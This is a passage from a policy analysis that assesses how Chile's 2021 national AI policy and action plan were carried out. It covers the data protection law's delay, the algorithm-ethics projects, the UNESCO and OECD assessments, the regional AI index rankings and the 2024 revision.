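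The new data protection law creates an agency with power to impose fines. According to *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from the national cybersecurity agency (ANCI), fines can reach 20,000 monthly tax units, and the law brings Chile's rules into line with those of the European Union. The law also goes well beyond anything in the 2021 policy by giving people rights against significant decisions based only on automated processing, including a right to human intervention.

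These protections have not yet taken effect. The law was due to come into force on 1 December 2026, and the agency was supposed to be operating by 1 June. In August, Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that the agency did not yet exist in practice and that the associations of large companies were asking for a delay, citing legal uncertainty.

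The government then proposed to postpone the law by a year, arguing that companies and public bodies needed time to adapt and that the agency needed time to issue rules (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). It also wanted to enlarge the agency's board from three members to five. In November, Congress settled on 15 October 2027 as the new start date (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The final bill allows the board to be appointed early (El Mostrador, *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026).

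The plan deserves little credit for this law, because it was meant only to speed up the law's passage and Congress still took three more years. The delay matters for the policy as a whole because the drafters relied on this law for much of the legal protection they chose not to write themselves.

### The oversight of algorithms

The promised census of AI in public bodies became initiative 72, for which MinCiencia and the General Secretariat of the Presidency were responsible. Its results were to go into an AI observatory, initiative 109, which would also present successful cases to other agencies. Both initiatives were recommendations. The plan scheduled the observatory to start in 2021, a year before the census.

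Neither appears in the ministry's 2024 list of results. Given how the list ends, this does not prove that the government never did them, but a working register of the state's AI systems would have been an obvious result to include. The plan did include a survey of AI adoption run by the Digital Government Division, under way since 2020. The survey is useful for statistics, but it is a poor substitute for a public list of systems that people could look up.

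The decree had dropped the consultation draft's idea of grading AI applications by how critical they were, but the action plan kept it as Initiative 116. MinCiencia would set up a working group in 2021 to define the criteria and decide how to safeguard each grade, through self-regulation or, where required, bills. The ministry had confirmed this initiative.

No group on criteria for critical applications appears in the ministry's later account. Aisén Etcheverry, who had sat on the policy's expert committee, became minister of science in March 2023. A month later, Mediabanco reported, she called the 2021 experts back together, along with some new members, to discuss recent advances in AI and their social and ethical effects. ChatGPT was one of the reasons. The revived advisory committee had a much broader subject than criteria for critical applications.

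The government's 2024 AI bill addressed the question of grading by sorting AI systems by risk. According to a legal overview reposted by Derecho Artificial and written after the data protection law, the bill was in its second stage, before the Senate's Commission on Challenges of the Future. The bill is consistent with the plan, which allowed for the possibility that bills would be necessary. But the 2021 initiative probably had little to do with the bill, which came from a different government after a change in the technology that nobody had planned for.

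The best-documented initiative is number 120, on the ethical use of algorithms in automated decisions. It was one of only two initiatives in execution under axis 3. The Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez ran it as the Ethical Algorithms project. The plan lists the IDB, MinCiencia, the state purchasing agency ChileCompra and the Digital Government Division as partners. Hermosilla directed the university's GobLab, which explains why her presentation is much more detailed than the plan.

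The project began with training. Between March and May 2021, 40 officials from 33 public services took an eight-session course on designing such projects ethically, and 210 companies earned certification through shorter courses for the private sector. Some of the public services then applied to become pilot partners.

In the next phase, the team worked on two public tenders, one for a data model at the public health insurer FONASA and one for an external audit at the public defender's office. It helped write requirements on transparency, fairness, privacy and responsibility into the terms. It would then follow the contract and evaluate the system before field testing. The team also planned a purchasing directive and a draft of standard tender terms for August 2022.

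By 2024 the project had produced guides, tools, rules and pilots with nine public and private organisations, according to the Ministerio de Ciencia. These results are more practical than most of the policy's promises on ethics. The policy gave the project a place in a national programme, but the work had already started in 2020. The IDB's innovation arm and the state research agency ANID funded it.

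### Consumers, cybersecurity and the Asia cable

Initiative 138 is the clearest example of a promise that was kept. The consumer agency SERNAC had confirmed that in 2022 it would write a circular for sellers who use AI, with principles and good practices. It issued one in January 2022, less than three months after the launch. It is reasonable to give the plan some credit, although SERNAC may well have been preparing the text already. The circular has limited force because SERNAC's interpretations of the law bind only its own officials, not companies.

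Under initiative 162, which was confirmed, MinCiencia would take part in the debate on the cybersecurity framework bill so that it dealt properly with AI. Under initiative 163, a recommendation, the interior ministry and MinCiencia would bring AI into the bill for a National Cybersecurity Agency. The framework law, Law 21.663, was published in April 2024, and the agency began work in January 2025. Their existence does not in itself show that the initiatives succeeded, because the initiatives aimed to have AI covered in the bills, not to create the law or the agency.

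Both rows refer to the bills as separate projects, and the interior ministry was already responsible for the field, so the law and the agency would almost certainly exist without the AI policy. Crediting the plan would require evidence that MinCiencia's participation changed what the law does about AI, and the law's existence doesn't show that.

The Asia cable, initiative 40, had been under way since 2019. The plan described an undersea cable between Chile and the Asia-Pacific region that would make Chile the entry point for South American data traffic. The first step was a feasibility study. In January 2024, Google and the state infrastructure company Desarrollo País announced an agreement to build the Humboldt cable, which is to run from Valparaíso to Sydney through French Polynesia. Traffic to Asia will depend on onward connections from Australia.

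The cable would substantially advance the policy's goal of a southern-hemisphere hub. But it was already a telecommunications project with its own backers two years before the plan, and the AI policy seems to have contributed little beyond listing it.

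## How outside bodies and later governments judged it

UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) examines how well prepared Chile was to use AI ethically. It covers far more than the 2021 policy, but four of its twenty recommendations concern that policy and its action plan.

UNESCO designed the assessment to help governments apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and Chile was the first country to complete it. The assessment began with a questionnaire on five areas: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. In June and July 2023 the assessors held discussions on six themes, including work, democracy and regulation. More than 200 people joined roundtables in six regions, and more than 100 experts took part online. The assessors based the recommendations on the questionnaire, the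 discussions and foreign examples.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in November 2021, a month after Chile launched its policy. The Chilean drafters could not have worked from the final text, so they deserve little blame for not explicitly including UNESCO's principles. The findings about what happened after the launch are more useful for judging the policy.

### What UNESCO praised and what it found missing

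UNESCO called the participatory drafting a global reference. It based its description of the process on the ministry's own documents, and its figure of 6,000 participants in the first stage matches neither official total.

It also praised Boric's government for keeping the policy after a change of coalition, which is the stronger compliment because a change of government can halt such work. Mexico launched the region's first AI strategy in March 2018, and a new government took office that December. According to the OECD's *LAC Artificial Intelligence strategies*, a chapter of a regional study on AI in the public sector, Mexican officials reported that much of the country's digital government work then stopped.

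The experts consulted for the UNESCO assessment named nine obstacles to AI policy and regulation in Chile. The policy's drafters could not have removed some of these, such as slow lawmaking, four-year presidential terms and a shortage of money. Others were problems the policy had set out to reduce. Agencies still needed clear rules for managing and sharing data, many public officials knew little about AI or its governance, and ministries had trouble agreeing on priorities.

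UNESCO's legal findings are more damaging. Nobody in Chile had a duty to tell citizens or consumers that an AI system was in use. UNESCO also knew of no effort to assess existing rules related to AI, or of any plan to start one soon. The 2021 policy had promised such a review under its objective on regulatory certainty, but two years later the work had apparently not begun.

### The advice on the plan, its governance and its evaluation

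UNESCO gave high priority to updating the policy. It wanted the government to add the UNESCO principles, revise the axis on ethics, and write a new section on institutions, monitoring and evaluation.

The assessors advised MinCiencia to review the status of the action plan's initiatives, assess how far the responsible bodies had carried them out, and set new priorities that fitted those bodies' agendas. Decrees or funding in the national budget could then protect the new plan. This advice suggests that the assessors had not reviewed the initiatives themselves, so their report is weak evidence of how much of the plan the government carried out.

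The assessors proposed giving one institution an explicit mandate to implement the policy and oversee progress. They also suggested formalising the Interministerial Committee and giving it powers beyond "sporadic consultations". The committee had apparently done little of the governing it had offered to do in 2021. Yet in their advice on updating the policy, the assessors described Chile's AI governance as robust, which is hard to reconcile with "sporadic consultations" unless "robust" refers to the formal structure.

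The last of the four recommendations was to create early assessment mechanisms. UNESCO found that Chile "still lacks tracking mechanisms" to judge whether its AI programmes were effective. It advised the government to choose indicators, use the existing system through which public services report on their commitments, and publish a compliance report on the new action plan in 2025.

UNESCO rated this recommendation as low priority, below changes to the plan and its governance. That order is odd, because a government that doesn't know which measures worked has little basis for deciding which to keep. The scoring method may explain it. UNESCO chose its top priorities by their effect on several of the assessment's indicators, and evaluating a policy does little to raise those.

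### How independent the assessment was

Foresight Consulting, which ran the assessment in Chile and drafted the report, published an account of the work a year later (Foresight Consulting, 2024). Its team included José Antonio Guridi, who had coordinated the drafting of the policy at MinCiencia. Aisén Etcheverry, the minister who received the report, had sat on the 2021 expert committee and, according to Mediabanco, said she had been part of building the policy. People who had helped make the policy were therefore involved in both conducting the assessment and receiving its report.

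Foresight described its task as gathering information for UNESCO and producing ideas for the ministry's update of the policy. It found officials eager to talk about their AI work when it asked them as a group and "without framing it as an evaluation". That is a sensible way to get busy officials to share information, but it is unlikely to reveal what they failed to do. The 300 participants also counted as part of the government's consultation for the 2024 revision. The assessment was closer to the first stage of that revision than to a separate judgement of the policy.

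Guridi's involvement does not make the findings wrong. UNESCO named him in the acknowledgements, and his knowledge of the policy's history could have saved the team a lot of time. But the praise for the drafting process should carry less weight. The report describes the ministry's "Future" team, which Guridi had coordinated, as a diverse group of professionals. It also says the working groups aimed for inclusive representation, "although not explicitly stated", which reads like an insider's recollection. The criticisms are more credible because the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of monitoring or the weakness of the committee.

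### The OECD's study and its database

For its regional study, the OECD compared six countries' strategies, including Peru's, which was still a draft, by checking for features that help a government carry out its plans.

| Country | Specific actions | Measurable goals | Responsible bodies | Timeframes | Funding mechanism | Monitoring instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
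| Brazil | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Colombia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peru | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uruguay | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Only Colombia did better than Chile. Chile's plan names a responsible body for each action, while Argentina's does so only for each broad area. Chile got partial credit for timeframes because its plan has starting dates but no deadlines.

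The mark for measurable goals seems generous because few of the AI-specific initiatives included a figure. The marks for funding and monitoring are easier to accept. UNESCO reported a public budget of 26 billion pesos (about US$32 million) for the plan, but that total does not specify how a ministry should pay for a particular initiative.

The OECD also judged that Chile's strategy was mainly about industry and gave less attention to the strategic use of AI in government than other strategies in the region did. The OECD's study compared documents, and the organisation warned that having these features does not guarantee success.

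The OECD's policy database lists a mechanism for monitoring each action in the plan, whereas UNESCO found that tracking was missing. Chile's own contact point added the OECD entry in July 2025, but parts of it are clearly out of date, as it still describes the launch as planned for early 2021. The mechanism may be little more than the plan's columns for status and responsible body. UNESCO's finding is the better guide, at least for 2023.

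The entry also records that nobody had evaluated the policy, and this had not changed when an OECD analyst updated the entry in December 2025, more than four years after the launch. A government contact has little reason to hide a completed evaluation, so this is fairly good evidence that the government had not commissioned one. It is weaker evidence that nobody had audited individual programmes or reviewed their budgets, because the contact might not count such work as an evaluation of the policy.

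### Why first place in the regional index proves little

Chilean ministers have more often cited a ranking, the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which compares countries in the region each year. CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, developed it and now produces it with CEPAL, the United Nations economic commission for the region. According to CEPAL's *ILIA 2025*, the 2025 edition combined more than 100 sub-indicators in three dimensions: enabling factors; research, development and adoption; and governance.

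Chile ranked first in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) in October 2026, for the fourth year running, according to Corvalán's *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (2026). It scored 71.4 points. Brazil scored 68.4, Uruguay 67 and fourth-placed Colombia 56.8, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). By this measure, Chile has met one of the 2021 policy's goals, which was to lead Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031.

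It is unclear whether the policy caused that lead. The index first appeared in 2023, so it has no score for Chile from before the policy. A different index had already placed Chile second in Latin America in 2020. Fast internet and strong universities, which help Chile's score, took much longer than two years to build. Chile could also stay first while making little progress if its neighbours made less.

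In its summary of the 2023 index, the Ministerio de Ciencia listed among Chile's strengths a national policy with high public participation and institutions to follow it up. If the index gives points for having a policy, the total score is not independent evidence that the policy worked. The ministry's claim about follow-up also fits badly with UNESCO's finding, in the same year, that tracking was missing.

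CENIA's position raises a similar problem. Mediabanco reported that Etcheverry credited the policy with giving Chile the centre, although the action plan does not list it. CENIA produces the index, which covers whether countries have specialised AI research centres, so the centre's own existence probably raises Chile's score. Álvaro Soto, its founding director, also sat on the expert committee for the 2024 revision.

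CEPAL's involvement is a partial safeguard, but Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026) state in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* that their volume of country sheets and methods had no editorial review and that its opinions are their own. The group of assessors is also small. CEPAL's *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* includes "Guridi and team, from Foresight" in what appears to be a list of thanks.

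This doesn't mean that CENIA tilted the result, and its staff have been fairly restrained about it. Antonia Moreno, who works at CENIA and is the index's executive secretary, told the radio station Cooperativa that Chile was doing well in the index but still had much to do (*Vanguardia chilena en IA bajo examen*, 2026). Chile's lead over Brazil is only three points, and a reasonable change in how the index weighs its indicators might reverse the order. Giving more weight to computing capacity, for example, would favor Brazil, which has 92% of the region's capacity for AI, compared with 8% for the other 19 countries together.

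The 2026 edition compared the region with Germany, Spain, Estonia, Portugal and Singapore. Corvalán reported large gaps in infrastructure, research and adoption, as well as a warning that AI strategies were advancing faster than their funding. About 85% of the 20 countries had a national strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia had a budget to carry theirs out, according to both TeleSemana and El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026). Chile, though ranked first, therefore still lacked the funding that the OECD had found missing from its first plan.

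### What the 2024 revision changed

Boric's government presented its revision on 7 May 2024. The decree approving it, published in January 2025, repealed Decree 20 of 2021, so the first policy was in force for a little over three years of its planned ten. The revision kept much of its content.

The revision kept the three axes and the 2031 horizon. In its designed edition, the Ministerio de Ciencia marked 15 of the 34 objectives as new, 14 of them in the third axis, now called "governance and ethics". The first two axes barely changed. The government evidently thought that the 2021 policy had the right approach to talent, infrastructure and research, but that its treatment of AI's social effects was outdated.

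Some of the objectives that the ministry labelled "new" overlapped with the 2021 policy. It marked the use of AI against the climate crisis as new, but the 2021 policy already had an objective on it. It also marked all three objectives on work as new, although the 2021 policy covered retraining and a review of labour law. Five subjects did gain chapters of their own: international cooperation, the environment, inclusion, children, and cultural heritage. Disinformation and digital violence also appeared as an objective.

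The general objective changed from putting Chile at the global forefront to encouraging the ethical and responsible development and use of AI. The revision also partly reversed two of the changes that had weakened the 2020 draft. Protecting workers from violations of their rights became an objective again. On regulation, the designed edition's table of objectives still lists "regulatory certainty", but the text in the decree calls for a comprehensive regulatory framework. It also restores the responsible "use" of AI, which the 2021 version had left out.

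The government dropped the chapter on consumers and the objective of making Chile a global hub for the southern hemisphere. It also dropped the targets for postgraduates, economic growth and women in the AI industry, which were three of the five based on the OECD average. The other two, for AI research and women in research, remain.

Removing the growth target was sensible because nobody had a way to measure it. The remaining research target is still unclear. The Ministerio de Ciencia added a footnote giving an OECD average of 2.74 for 2020 and a Chilean value of 0.33, without naming the unit. These look like percentages of GDP spent on all research, in which case they don't measure AI research.

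Creating indicators of AI productivity is the first objective of the second axis, as it was in 2021. The ministry conceded that AI adoption in Chile was low, far from what the policy needed, and that there were few reliable data on it. It also said the policy had helped with both indicators and adoption. At the launch, however, Etcheverry said that 24% of micro-enterprises, 30% of small and medium-sized firms and 35% of large ones were adopting AI, according to Marca Chile's *Minister of Science presents new Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024). Those shares may count very light use, but they are hard to reconcile with the ministry's description.

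The government followed only part of UNESCO's advice. It updated the policy and replaced the action plan, but the decree has no section on monitoring and evaluation. The new plan is a clear improvement on the old one, whose entries were mostly unconfirmed recommendations without deadlines. It has 177 actions, and the responsible ministries committed to completing 100 of them by 2026, before the end of Boric's term. Marca Chile also announced "biannual" monitoring by 14 ministries, which could mean twice a year or every two years.

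Boric left office in March 2026, so the deadline for those 100 actions has passed. A compliance report like the one UNESCO recommended for 2025 would show how many the ministries completed. Three months before the deadline, the OECD's database listed no evaluation.

The government presented its risk-based AI bill alongside the revision. The bill would create binding duties, which the 2021 policy had avoided. Members of Congress had already introduced their own bill in April 2023. UNESCO had advised the government to open a debate on legislation and suggested banning some uses, such as mass surveillance without proper consent.

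### The change of course in 2026

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026. His government has set six science priorities for 2026 to 2030 and plans to rewrite the AI bill without risk categories. Piñera's government had already removed a similar scheme, which graded applications, from the 2020 draft of the policy.

At the presentation of the regional index in October, Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, acknowledged the country's efforts on AI. She said the government was studying how Chile could build on its minerals and mining tradition to enter other parts of the industry, such as semiconductors. "We should have started earlier," she said, according to TeleSemana.

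The 2024 revision replaced the 2021 text and runs to 2031 unless a president repeals or replaces it by decree. New science priorities do not repeal it, though they may determine which parts get money and staff. The OECD listed the policy as active in December 2025, before Kast took office, so the listing does not indicate what his government will do with it.
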